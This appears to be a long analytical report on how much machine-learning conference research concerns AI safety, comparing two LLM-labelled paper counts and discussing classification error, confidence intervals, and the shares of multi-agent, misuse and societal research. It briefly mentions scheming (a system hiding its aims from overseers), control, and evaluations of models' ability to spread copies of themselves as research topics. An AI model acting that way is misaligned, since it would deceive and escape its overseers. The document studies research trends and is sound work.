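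Confirmed safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers. That share grew roughly 13-fold, but the multiple depends heavily on stage 2. Silva and Oduro report that the share after stage 1 was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year. If the gap was 1.5 points throughout, the stage 1 share rose from about 2% to about 8%, only a fourfold increase. The rise of about six percentage points is more dependable because it is the same in both calculations.

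### Two similar curves

The two projects found very similar shares of safety papers in the years they both cover. The table gives the number of safety papers out of all accepted papers. The middle column covers the Tracker's three conferences, and the right column covers Silva and Oduro's ten.

| Year | Three conferences | Ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 of 2,701 (0.3%) | – |
| 2020 | 26 of 3,669 (0.7%) | 34 of 6,946 (0.5%) |
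| 2021–2022 | 79 of 9,672 (0.8%) | 126 of 16,935 (0.7%) |
| 2023 | 101 of 6,619 (1.5%) | 160 of 10,736 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 of 8,905 (4.2%) | 580 of 14,513 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 of 12,249 (6.1%) | 1,282 of 20,160 (6.4%) |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 of 11,979 (8.3%) | – |

This is weaker confirmation than it looks because the projects are far from independent. Both used DeepSeek models, and their classes have nearly the same names. All 17 of the Tracker's subdomains are among Silva and Oduro's 19. The corpora also overlap, since ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supply about 59% of the papers from the ten conferences.

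Interpretability is the largest subdomain in both projects. The next largest are alignment training (training models to behave as intended), red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and adversarial robustness (how well a system withstands adversarial examples).

| Subdomain | Share of 2,328 papers (three conferences) | Share of 2,182 papers (ten conferences) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
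| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |

Adversarial robustness and red-teaming together make up 25% of the safety papers in each project, but the projects split that share between the two labels very differently. The split probably depends on small differences in the prompts, since a paper that attacks a chatbot and then proposes a defense fits either label. The combined figure is therefore a more reliable measure of how much safety research deals with attacks than either part alone.

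The projects also disagree about the early years. Adversarial robustness was the largest area in the Tracker from 2020 to 2022, whereas Silva and Oduro put more than half of the safety papers from 2020 in a group for interpretability and understanding. Their rule on image classifiers could explain the difference, but the projects counted only 26 and 34 safety papers in 2020, so a few borderline decisions would also be enough to produce it.

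Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, and Silva and Oduro write that it "almost disappeared". These percentages correspond to about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025, so the amount of this research at the ten conferences hardly changed while other safety research grew.

### What kappa measures

To test their labels, Silva and Oduro gave the same prompts to Gemma 4, a model from Google, for samples of 400 papers in stage 1 and 454 in stage 2. They weighted the results to represent the whole corpus. In stage 1, DeepSeek and Gemma agreed on whether to keep or drop 98% of papers. Some of this agreement would occur even if both models chose at random, because both drop most papers. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for that:

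κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. DeepSeek kept 12.1% of the corpus, and by the weighted estimate Gemma would have kept 12.5%. If both chose papers at random at those rates, they would both keep 1.5% and both drop 76.9%, so they would agree on 78.4%:

κ = (0.98 − 0.784) ÷ (1 − 0.784) ≈ 0.91

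The published value is 0.89, and rounding accounts for the difference.

| Decision | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop the paper (stage 1) | 98% | 0.89 |
| Confirm the paper (stage 2) | 85% | 0.46 |
| Choose a subdomain group (stage 2) | 85% | 0.83 |

The two stage 2 decisions have the same rate of agreement but very different kappas. DeepSeek confirmed 77% of the papers it had kept, and two models that each confirm most papers will often agree by chance. Chance agreement is much lower when the models choose among several subdomain groups.

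The published figures imply that Gemma confirmed roughly 90% of the papers, so using it for this step would have raised the combined number of confirmed safety and ethics papers by about a sixth. One author reviewed the 34 sampled papers on which the models disagreed about confirmation and sided with DeepSeek in 29 cases, which supports using DeepSeek, the stricter model.

The kappa of 0.83 for subdomain groups is weak evidence of agreement on small topics. It measures agreement on broad groups, seven for safety and seven for ethics, and only about 100 of the 454 sampled papers came from the safety class. Multi-agent safety shares a group with scalable oversight, so the models' labels could differ on every multi-agent paper and still fall in the same group.

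### Why agreement doesn't show accuracy

Two models can agree because they make the same mistake. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models often choose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models do so more often. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the two have no publicly stated connection. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a legal question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Combining 15 models by majority vote did not remove the shared mistakes. The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

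These results come from multiple-choice tests, where two models can both be wrong and still choose different answers. When the only options are "keep" and "drop", two models that are both wrong always agree. DeepSeek and Gemma also received the same definitions and the same instruction to keep uncertain papers. If an unclear definition led both to keep the same 1,000 irrelevant papers, kappa would remain high.

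The human review can't reveal such errors, because it covered only disagreements. One author made 131 judgments on 124 papers, some about how the papers treat race, and matched DeepSeek's label in 96 cases (73%). That figure doesn't measure accuracy across the corpus, where the two models usually agreed. In stage 1, the author sided with DeepSeek in 12 of 30 disagreements and with Gemma in 18. In all 18, DeepSeek had kept a paper that the author would have dropped, which fits the instruction to keep uncertain papers.

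The review found no paper that DeepSeek had wrongly dropped in stage 1, but it was unlikely to find one. The sample included only 200 of the roughly 61,000 dropped papers. If one in 200 of the dropped papers were about safety, spread evenly among the rest, the corpus would be missing about 300 safety papers. The sample would contain only one of them on average, and the author would see it only if Gemma disagreed with DeepSeek.

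To measure accuracy, people would have to label a random sample of papers, including ones on which the models agree, without seeing the models' answers. Even then, one reader's judgment would be a weak standard, since CSET's readers agreed on only 75% of the articles they both marked. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that they can't report how often people agree because they had only one annotator. They also compared their labels with an earlier dataset, but the two define safety too differently for the comparison to test accuracy.

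### Why rare topics are hard to count

A small error rate matters much more for a rare topic than for a common one. Let p be the topic's true share, and let the false-positive rate be the fraction of all other papers that the model wrongly counts. Then:

observed share = p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

In an invented corpus of 10,000 papers, 100 are on the topic, so p is 1%. A model with a recall of 80% finds 80 of them. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also counts 99 of the other 9,900 papers. The observed share is 179 out of 10,000, or 1.8%, and 55% of the papers it counts are wrong. The same model does much better on common topics:

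| True share | Observed share | Fraction of counted papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.2% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 55% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 19% |
| 20% | 16.8% | 5% |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a general rule for when such a model overestimates a topic's share. With these error rates, the model overestimates any share below about 4.8% and underestimates any share above that. False positives also make relative changes look smaller. If the topic's true share doubled from 1% to 2%, the observed share would rise only from 1.8% to 2.6%.

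For safety research as a whole, the low counts in the early years limit how much of the growth false positives could explain. In 2020, Silva and Oduro's procedure confirmed only 0.5% of papers as safety research, so its false-positive rate that year can't have been much above 0.5%. At that rate, false positives would account for at most about half a percentage point of the 6.4% confirmed in 2025. The rate may have risen as more papers dealt with language models, but it would have to be at least six times higher to explain most of the growth.

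The error in the counts for small subdomains has no such limit. For example, only 19 of the 2,182 safety papers carry the label "multi-agent safety". Nobody has published how often the model wrongly gives papers that label, but if it did so for 0.5% of the safety papers on other topics, about 11 of the 19 would be wrong.

### Correcting the count

Researchers who know a model's error rates can solve the equation for p. The solution is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

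true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (0.0179 − 0.01) ÷ (0.8 − 0.01) = 0.01, or 1%, the true share. Multiplying the number of selected papers by precision and dividing by recall gives the same result, but precision depends on how common the topic is. The model in the table has a precision of 45% when the true share is 1% and 81% when it is 5%. The Rogan–Gladen formula works for both shares if the model's recall and false-positive rate stay the same.

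The error rates are hard to measure accurately enough. Lee and colleagues recommend estimating them from a calibration set, which is a collection of documents labelled by both people and the model. Suppose the model wrongly counts five of 500 papers that researchers have read and found to be off-topic. The best estimate of the false-positive rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.3%. Even if recall is known to be exactly 80%, the true share of papers on the topic could then be anything from zero to 1.7%. With 100 errors in 10,000 off-topic papers, the range for the true share would narrow to about 0.7% to 1.2%, but few research teams could read that many.

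The correction can also mislead when error rates differ between the groups being compared. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied language models that grade the answers of other models. In one comparison, he applied the same error rates to two models' answers, and the corrected result put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. He warns that the correction becomes unstable when recall is close to the false-positive rate, because the formula then divides by a number near zero.

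Comparing years carries the same risk. Suppose the topic's true share stays at 1%, but the model's false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.5% because more papers on other subjects now use similar language. The observed share rises from 1.8% to 2.3%. Correcting both years with the old error rates gives an apparent rise from 1% to 1.6%, a larger false increase than in the uncorrected shares. Each period therefore needs its own calibration set.

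For a rare topic, reading every paper that the model counted takes much less work. In the corpus of 10,000, a person would read 179 abstracts and remove the 99 that were counted wrongly. The actual multi-agent counts are even smaller, at 45 papers in the Tracker and 19 in Silva and Oduro's study, so one person could check both sets in a day or two. The corrected count would be a minimum, because it would omit the papers that the model missed among the tens of thousands it labelled as something else.

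## The share of multi-agent and cooperative research

The counts of 45 and 19 papers are the most direct evidence on how much safety research concerns interacting AI systems. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports the Tracker's 45, which make up 1.9% of its 2,328 safety papers. The 19 that Silva and Oduro found make up 0.9% of their 2,182. Among all accepted papers on any subject, that is about one in 1,240 for the Tracker and one in 3,650 for Silva and Oduro.

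### Margins of error for small counts

A count of 19 could easily have been 14 or 25 if the conferences had accepted slightly different papers. A 95% confidence interval shows how large this chance variation might be. The textbook formula is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of papers. It works badly for rare topics. If a study finds no papers on a topic among 80, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, even though the true share could be above zero.

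The Wilson interval, which Silva and Oduro use for their own results, avoids this by calculating the chance variation from the possible true share, s, instead of the observed one. It contains every s for which:

|p − s| ≤ 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

The Tracker's 45 multi-agent papers are consistent with a true share of about 1.4% to 2.6%. If the true share were just under 1.45%, the expected count would be 34, and the actual count would rarely exceed 45 by chance. If it were 2.58%, the expected count would be 60, and the actual count would rarely fall below 45. The table gives the same calculation for three other small subdomains, including control (keeping an AI system from doing damage even if it is misaligned).

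| Subdomain | Tracker (2,328 papers) | Silva and Oduro (2,182 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent safety | 45: 1.9% (1.4–2.6%) | 19: 0.9% (0.6–1.4%) |
| Agent foundations | 27: 1.2% (0.8–1.7%) | 37: 1.7% (1.2–2.3%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34: 1.5% (1.0–2.0%) | 14: 0.6% (0.4–1.1%) |
| Control | 9: 0.4% (0.2–0.7%) | 2: 0.1% (0.0–0.3%) |

Both projects classified every paper rather than a sample, so the intervals estimate how much the shares could have varied if different papers had been accepted. They don't account for labelling errors, which could easily matter more.

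### Why one count is twice the other

The two intervals for multi-agent safety don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, especially since the two corpora share many papers.

The difference in the years covered could explain the whole gap. The Tracker includes 999 safety papers from 2026, a year that Silva and Oduro left out. If the Tracker's share before 2026 was the same 0.9% that they found, about 12 of its 1,329 earlier safety papers would be on multi-agent safety. That would leave 33 for 2026, or 3.3% of that year's total, nearly a fourfold rise in the share. Such a rise is possible, given how quickly companies began to deploy language-model agents, but it would be very sudden.

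Different definitions could also explain much of the gap. Silva and Oduro's second stage removed 990 candidates that mentioned safety only as a side note. It would have removed a paper about training agents to cooperate that mentions safety only in its last sentence, whereas the Tracker apparently kept such papers.

The two models may also have sorted papers differently between multi-agent safety and agent foundations. A proof that two idealized agents will cooperate if they can read each other's code, for example, could reasonably go under either label. Multi-agent safety is larger than agent foundations in the Tracker and smaller in Silva and Oduro's study, but the two subdomains' combined share of safety papers is 3.1% in the Tracker and 2.6% in the study, a much smaller gap than for multi-agent safety alone. The explanation based on years would account for the same pattern, because the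 share of agent foundations was shrinking and that of multi-agent safety may have been growing. Comparing the labels of papers that appear in both corpora would show which explanation is right.

Silva and Oduro's model could also record a secondary subdomain, but their published totals exclude it, so the 19 papers don't include those where multi-agent safety was the secondary subdomain.

### Too few papers for a trend

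Neither write-up gives yearly counts for multi-agent safety, so the published totals don't show how its share has changed. Silva and Oduro report yearly shares only for broad groups, and they group the 19 multi-agent papers with 113 on scalable oversight. The Tracker's website plots each subdomain by year, and its data files list every paper, so anyone can sort the 45 by date.

The number of multi-agent safety papers almost certainly rose. The Tracker found only 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023. If 1.9% of those were about multi-agent safety, that makes about four papers, compared with 41 since then.

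Even yearly counts would give little information about the share. Suppose 7 of the 744 safety papers from 2025 and 20 of the 999 from 2026 were about multi-agent safety. The share would have doubled, from 0.9% to 2.0%, but the intervals (0.5–1.9% and 1.3–3.1%) would still overlap. Before 2024, a single paper could change a year's share by one to eleven percentage points.

### None of 80 company papers

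The companies that build the most capable models might have different priorities from the field as a whole. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites by hand, and used a program to search arXiv for papers with certain words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. The corrected version of the study includes 80 papers, some of which had been wrongly excluded because of an error in the code.

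Delaney and colleagues assigned each paper to whichever of 11 categories fit it best, and none went to multi-agent safety. The largest categories were enhancing human feedback, with 31 papers, and mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), with 19.

The study's count of 0 out of 80 doesn't show that these companies neglected multi-agent safety more than other researchers did. The Wilson interval for that count runs from 0% to 4.6%, which includes both conference shares. If 1.9% of safety papers in general are about multi-agent safety, a random set of 80 would contain none about a fifth of the time. If the share is 0.9%, that would happen about half the time.

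Delaney and colleagues point out that it also missed relevant work. DeepMind had developed Melting Pot, a set of tests for tendencies such as cooperation when several agents interact. Papers on work like this fell outside the study because the first author worked elsewhere, because DeepMind's website didn't link to them, or because a title such as "Melting Pot 2.0" contained none of the keywords. DeepMind also has a Game Theory and Multi-Agent team, which doesn't describe its work in terms of safety, though some of it is probably relevant.

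Assigning each paper to only one category probably matters less here. Delaney and colleagues discuss debate between two AI systems under the human feedback category and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning under power-seeking, but neither topic clearly belongs to multi-agent safety.

*IAPS*, a LessWrong post about the study, calls counting papers a crude way to value a company's safety work, because it ignores quality and sometimes misses valuable research that isn't a paper. Melting Pot, for example, is valuable partly for the tests that other researchers can run, but a count would record it as a paper or two.

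Delaney and colleagues also suggest reasons companies might avoid the subject. When systems from several companies interact badly, it may be unclear who is at fault, whereas people can usually blame the developer when a single system fails. Each company therefore has less to fear from regulators or from damage to its reputation. Joint tests by competitors could also raise antitrust concerns. But customers will want agents that work well with other agents, which gives companies a commercial reason to do some of this research. Delaney and colleagues think the area may progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or academics support it.

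If Delaney and colleagues are right, a company would have reason to neglect multi-agent risks even if nobody there had pictured AI as a lone maximizer. But their argument rests on reasoning about incentives, and they didn't ask the companies how they chose their projects. The study is also getting old, since about three quarters of the Tracker's safety papers are from 2025 and 2026, after the last paper they counted.

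### Tags on forum posts

Forum posts may deal with interacting systems more often than conference papers do, since Critch and others made their case on the forums. The five clusters that Kirchner and colleagues found are too coarse to show whether they do. Another possible source of evidence is the tag "Multipolar Scenarios", which readers can attach to posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines these as scenarios in which no single AI or agent takes over the world.

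Counting the posts tagged *Multipolar Scenarios* on the AI Alignment Forum would be easy but unreliable, because readers add the tag by hand, sometimes long after a post appears. The tag's log shows that a reader added it to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* in 2024, when the post was already years old. An earlier count would have missed that post despite the word "multipolar" in its title. The log also includes *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, whose title suggests that it is mostly about turning language models into agents rather than multipolar scenarios.

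The definition doesn't match multi-agent safety well either. A post about several powerful AI companies competing in a world that no single system controls would fit the tag, even without covering how their systems interact. The tag might also exclude relevant posts, such as one about a thousand copies of one company's agent making the same mistake.

The tag does show that people discussed these risks before there was much conference work on safety. GreaterWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios*, a version of the page with exact dates, lists an April 2020 post by Jesse Clifton on AI systems with different assumptions about each other, a March 2021 essay by Critch on multipolar failure, and Akbir Khan's *Why multi-agent safety is important* from June 2022. The Tracker found only 105 safety papers on all topics from 2020 to 2022.

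### Multi-agent research that doesn't call itself safety

Most research on interacting agents isn't in any of these corpora. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several systems that affect each other's rewards, and game theory analyzes choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers in both fields publish at AAMAS, the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems, which neither conference study covers. Some of their papers also appear at the conferences the studies cover, where a model may classify them as general machine learning.

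The roughly 23,000 articles on ETO's autonomy page give a very rough idea of the scale, although many are about self-driving vehicles. If only 1% addressed risks from interacting systems, that would be 230 papers, five times the Tracker's count. The 1% is made up, but someone could quickly replace it with a measurement by reading a random sample of AAMAS papers. If 3 out of 300 qualified, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 0.3% to 2.9%.

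The hard part would be deciding which papers qualify, because a lot of ordinary research touches on miscoordination, conflict or collusion without studying them as risks. For example, a paper that trains warehouse robots to avoid blocking each other is about miscoordination, but its purpose is probably to make the warehouse faster. Critch had this kind of work in mind when he rated multi-agent reinforcement learning low for helpfulness. Melting Pot has a better claim to count, since it tests whether agents cooperate and can therefore reveal failures of cooperation.

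In Silva and Oduro's human review, the papers that DeepSeek had wrongly kept included game theory work that mentioned fairness only as a motivating example. Excluding these papers makes sense in a study of ethics and safety research. But a study that applies the same rule to cooperation will exclude papers that may help prevent conflict between AI systems, even though they were written for another reason.

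Some of the most direct evidence on the risks probably comes from economics and finance, where researchers have studied algorithms interacting in real markets rather than in laboratory experiments. Delaney and colleagues mention apparent collusion between fairly simple algorithms that set fuel prices, and the "flash crash" of 2010, when interactions between trading algorithms helped to briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market.

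It isn't clear how far such findings apply to newer systems. Delaney and colleagues note that AI systems can be copied exactly, so an agent may have to deal with copies of itself. Agents might also be able to show each other their code, which would make promises easier to believe. Research on people or companies is less informative about these situations, so a large outside literature would only partly address the complaint.

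There is even less evidence about cooperative AI's share, because neither the two conference studies nor Delaney and colleagues give it its own category. As Delaney and colleagues note, the original research agenda covered cooperation between AI systems, between AI systems and people, and between people with the help of AI. Only the first overlaps much with multi-agent safety. For example, a system that helps two neighbours settle a dispute would be cooperative AI, but it doesn't involve a risk from interacting AI systems. The 1.9% and 0.9% figures therefore can't be used as estimates of cooperative AI's share, which could be higher or lower.

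### How agent foundations shrank without losing papers

Shares can mislead even when every label is correct. Agent foundations nearly vanished as a share of the safety papers Silva and Oduro studied, but not in number. They found 37 agent foundations papers in all, which leaves about 23 for 2021 through 2024, or close to six a year.

| Agent foundations at the ten conferences | 2020 | 2025 | Change |
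|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | about 6 | about 8 | up by a third |
| Share of all accepted papers | 0.09% | 0.04% | down by about half |
| Share of safety papers | 17.6% | 0.6% | down by 96% |

The starting share, for 2020, is very uncertain because it is based on only 34 safety papers. Its Wilson interval runs from 8% to 34%, and Silva and Oduro mark shares from years with so few papers as unstable. Even if the share started at 8%, its fall would be steep.

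The number of multi-agent safety papers could also have grown while their share fell. Suppose Silva and Oduro's 19 papers included one from 2020 and 12 from 2025. The number would have risen twelvefold while the share fell from 2.9% to 0.9%. Far more people would be working on the problem, but a critic could cite the falling share as proof of growing neglect. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post that traces the field's history through events, funding and publications, reports that a combined keyword search for safety papers on arXiv finds 351 from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025. A topic therefore had to grow almost elevenfold over those years to keep its share.

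The number of papers on agent foundations shows whether researchers abandoned the topic, and that number didn't fall. The topic's share of all papers is a better measure of what people chose to work on as the field grew, and very few of the newcomers chose agent foundations.

Neither figure is much evidence about research outside conferences. MIRI has since moved away from agent foundations, and Delaney and colleagues quote it as having become "increasingly pessimistic" that the work would produce significant results in time. Their own sample had only two papers in safety by design, a category that included agent foundations, systems with formal safety guarantees and computer models of the human brain.

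*A genealogy of AI safety* reports that agent foundations barely shows up in its arXiv searches before 2024, because the term is newer than the research. Someone relying on that keyword count might conclude that the field was just getting started in 2024, the year MIRI turned to communications and policy.

### Other topics that are just as rare

The narrow version of the complaint is accurate for these conferences. Few of their safety papers were mainly about interacting AI systems, and even doubling the Tracker's count would leave the share below 4%.

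The explanation that the idea of a lone maximizer distracted researchers looks weaker, because the topics closest to that idea are about as rare as multi-agent safety. The Tracker has 43 papers on scheming and deception (where a system hides its aims from its overseers) and control combined, against 45 on multi-agent safety. In Silva and Oduro's study the figures are 16 and 19. Agent foundations is small in both. If fear of a single scheming superintelligence had determined what people published, one would expect these topics to have far more papers than multi-agent safety.

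Interpretability, alignment training and attacks on models all have far larger shares than multi-agent and cooperative research. Most of the work on these topics probably examines one model at a time, which fits the complaint that researchers study systems in isolation. They may do so for practical reasons, since one model is easier to experiment on than a market of many models. Some interpretability researchers surely worry about a lone superintelligence, but counting papers by topic doesn't separate them from colleagues who are only curious about how models work.

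Any count of publications also over-represents problems that researchers already know how to study. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the yearly review that added a section on multi-agent work, says it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". Critch's larger worry, about what happens when many AI systems and institutions interact for years, is much harder to turn into a conference paper than an experiment in which two chatbots bargain over a price. It might therefore remain rare in these counts even if many researchers took it seriously.

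## The share of misuse and societal research

In Silva and Oduro's study, misuse research is about 29 times as common as multi-agent safety research if it includes work on making models refuse harmful requests, and rarer if it doesn't. The share of societal research varies even more, from about 1% of safety papers to two thirds of a field that combines safety with AI ethics.

### From 0.5% to 26%

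Neither of the two conference projects has a category for misuse. The closest subdomains are biorisk and dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could, for example, help with a cyberattack. Research on red-teaming and safeguards is also relevant, since it looks for ways to make a model misbehave and ways to prevent that.

| What counts as misuse research | Silva and Oduro (2,182 safety papers) | Tracker (2,328 safety papers) |
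|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk | 12 (0.5%) | 58 (2.5%) |
| The same plus red-teaming and safeguards | 558 (26%) | 543 (23%) |
| The same plus adversarial robustness | 685 (31%) | 841 (36%) |

The projects' counts nearly agree when they include red-teaming and safeguards, but the narrow counts, which leave these out, differ almost fivefold. Differences between the lists of subdomains probably explain part of this gap. Silva and Oduro have separate labels for evaluations of harm and trustworthiness (91 papers) and for audits (13 papers), and the Tracker has neither. A paper that tests chatbots for several kinds of harmful output had no obvious place in the Tracker, so the model may have put it under dangerous capabilities. The Tracker also covers 2026, and it reports that dangerous-capability evaluations started from essentially zero.

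Even the narrow count includes some research on risks other than misuse. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), from DeepMind, tested models for persuasion and cybersecurity skills, but also for self-proliferation, the ability to spread copies of themselves, which would be dangerous even if nobody intended harm.

Silva and Oduro add papers on scheming and control to the 12, for a total of 28, or 1.3% of safety papers. They conclude that the catastrophic risks the field talks about in public are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work. This is right for conferences if red-teaming doesn't count, but the study left out the reports that accompany new models, where companies often publish their tests for dangerous capabilities. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched such documents from 2022 to 2025 for seven families of models, including GPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Cybersecurity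 and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats received more attention in 2024 and 2025. The search shows that companies discussed these threats, but not how much research they did on them.

### Does refusing harmful requests count?

Almost all of the difference between 0.5% and 26% comes from whether 546 papers on red-teaming and safeguards count as misuse research. The main reason to count them is that a model prevents some deliberate harm when it refuses to help a fraudster. Research on safeguards can therefore be about misuse even if it doesn't study the people who misuse models. Refusals are also one of the few measures an AI company can take without knowing who its malicious users are.

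The case against counting this work as misuse research is that much of it tests models without studying how people misuse them. A typical experiment might measure how often a model answers requests it should refuse. That doesn't show whether the answers would help anyone do something they couldn't otherwise do, or whether criminals use the system. Only 0.8% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro studied draw on deployed systems, and 1.1% use data from participants. Red-teaming can also uncover problems that involve no malicious user, such as a chatbot giving a patient dangerous advice.

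Only 22% of the study's red-teaming abstracts and 8% of its safeguards abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, which seems to support this objection. If only those abstracts counted as misuse research, it would make up about 5% of safety papers. But the prompt excluded general references to "harmful content" and to catastrophic risk. An abstract about stopping an AI from helping to build a weapon could therefore count as mentioning no harm, so 5% is probably too low.

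Work on refusals counts as misuse research if the term covers any study of deliberate harm, including how to prevent it. Even under that definition, the 26% figure is too high, because some of the papers concern accidents or insults rather than malicious users. Reading a random 100 of the 546 abstracts would give a much better estimate. If half of those 100 were about deliberate harm, the misuse share would be about 13%.

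Counting only safety papers also leaves out misuse research classified under other categories. Silva and Oduro's ethics class includes 187 papers on misinformation and public discourse and 27 on surveillance and policing. A study of a government that tracks its critics with face recognition would fall in the ethics class, although the harm is deliberate. Chalkidis and Søgaard similarly put disinformation under information hazards rather than malicious uses.

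*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) divides misuse between two categories. One covers using models for ransomware, phishing or commercially motivated misinformation, along with risks such as addictive products. The other covers misuse by "bad actors", along with privacy and attacks on AI systems. Because both categories include other topics and each paper gets only one label, adding them up doesn't give a total for misuse.

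### Societal research and the border with ethics

Silva and Oduro classify 28 papers, or 1.3% of their safety papers, as technical governance and policy. Of these, 21 are on policy and governance, six on strategy and forecasting, and one on the welfare of AI systems. The Tracker has 34 papers on policy and strategy, or 1.5%. Both shares are far below the 12% that Kirchner and colleagues found in their governance cluster in 2022, when they grouped arXiv papers and forum posts. Much governance research appears outside machine learning conferences.

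Silva and Oduro found that 246 safety abstracts (11.3%) refer to some harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 3,286 ethics abstracts (77.8%). Within safety, the rate ranges from 2% for interpretability to 46% for auditing, which is only about six papers. A single sentence is enough for an abstract to count, so the 11.3% includes papers that mention discrimination only in passing. The second model, Gemma, agreed with DeepSeek on 85% of these labels (kappa 0.70), and the human reviewer sided with DeepSeek in 25 of 32 cases where the two disagreed.

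The share depends most on whether AI ethics is included. Silva and Oduro confirmed 4,226 ethics papers, nearly twice the number of safety papers, and the two classes together contain 6,408.

| What counts as societal research | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and policy papers in the safety class | 28 | 1.3% of safety papers |
| Safety papers that mention harm to people or groups | 246 | 11.3% of safety papers |
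| Governance papers in both classes | 211 | 3.3% of both classes |
| The same plus all other ethics papers except those on fairness and privacy | 1,500 | 23% of both classes |
| All papers that mention harm to people or groups | 3,532 | 55% of both classes |
| All ethics papers plus the 28 governance papers | 4,254 | 66% of both classes |

The 66% is hard to defend as a measure of societal research, since about two thirds of the ethics papers are on fairness or privacy and many of these are technical. At NeurIPS and ICML, privacy accounts for almost half of all ethics papers. A proof that a training algorithm reveals less about individuals is useful to society, but it isn't research on institutions or politics. Leaving out all work on fairness and privacy would exclude too much, including studies of who loses jobs or loans when an algorithm discriminates. The share of the combined field that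 concerns AI's effects on groups, institutions and politics is probably between 23% and 66%. The 3.3% is more relevant for research on how to govern AI, which was closer to Critch's concern.

The definitions partly determine how societal papers are classified. Papers on social bias in language models go in the ethics class unless they treat it mainly as a safety problem. ETO's definition of safety instead includes unwanted bias, but papers on public policy are less likely to count under it.

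Research on race illustrates this division. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only eight mention race and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers with race as a substantial topic, mostly in the ethics class, and only three of these use the vocabulary of safety to describe racial harm. Some of the others study side effects of safety measures, such as the harm that filters for toxic language can do to people who speak African American English. A reader who looks only at safety papers would miss this evidence.

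Silva and Oduro argue that these patterns result from whose suffering the field regards as catastrophic. The vocabulary is good evidence that safety and ethics researchers describe harm differently, and this evidence doesn't depend on the class labels. It is weaker evidence about motives, because researchers may use the vocabulary common at whichever conference they submit to. The study also missed any discussion of race outside titles and abstracts.

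### More papers, smaller share

Societal research made up most of the combined field over the whole period, but perhaps not in 2025. From 2020 to 2025, the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 and the number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, so ethics fell from 90% of the two classes to 49%. Counting the 28 governance papers in the safety class as societal research would still leave its 2025 share just under half, even if all 28 were from that year.

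Ethics papers made up 6.0% of all accepted papers in 2025, slightly more than the 4.6% in 2020, but safety grew much faster. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, safety had 1,255 papers in 2025 and ethics had 836.

Within the safety class, the share of papers on robustness, defense, capability control and threat modeling rose from 18% in 2020 to 60% in 2025. These groups cover more than misuse, so their growth does not show how much misuse research grew. The 398 papers under capability control are all about alignment training, and the threat-modeling group includes work on scheming. The broad misuse count covers fewer than half of the 1,206 papers in these groups over the six years.

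The 18% is also based on only about six papers. The rise to 60% is too large to be due to chance, but part of it probably comes from the rule that keeps attacks on image classifiers out of the safety class. Silva and Oduro attribute the shift to the spread of chatbots, which gave researchers new systems to attack and defend.

The share of safety papers whose abstracts mention social harm hardly changed, from 10.6% in 2020 to 2022 to 11.3% in 2023 to 2025. The number of these papers rose more than thirteenfold, from about 17 to about 229. The earlier share is uncertain, with an interval from about 7% to 16%, so a moderate rise or fall in the share is possible.

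The share held steady, which is a little surprising. Interpretability papers, which rarely mention social harm, became a smaller part of the field, and red-teaming papers, which mention it more often, grew with the spread of chatbots. If papers on each topic had kept mentioning social harm at the same rate, the overall share should have risen. Within some topics, researchers may have become less likely to mention people, but 17 early papers are too few to establish that.

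### Mental health and everyday use

Some societal risks come from ordinary use, without an attacker or a malfunction. Chalkidis and Søgaard are concerned with deskilling, in which people lose abilities by leaving tasks to AI, and with addiction to chatbots. Their search of about 18,000 conference papers from 2025 found 10 on cognitive and mental health, about 0.5% of the papers they counted as safety research. They found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

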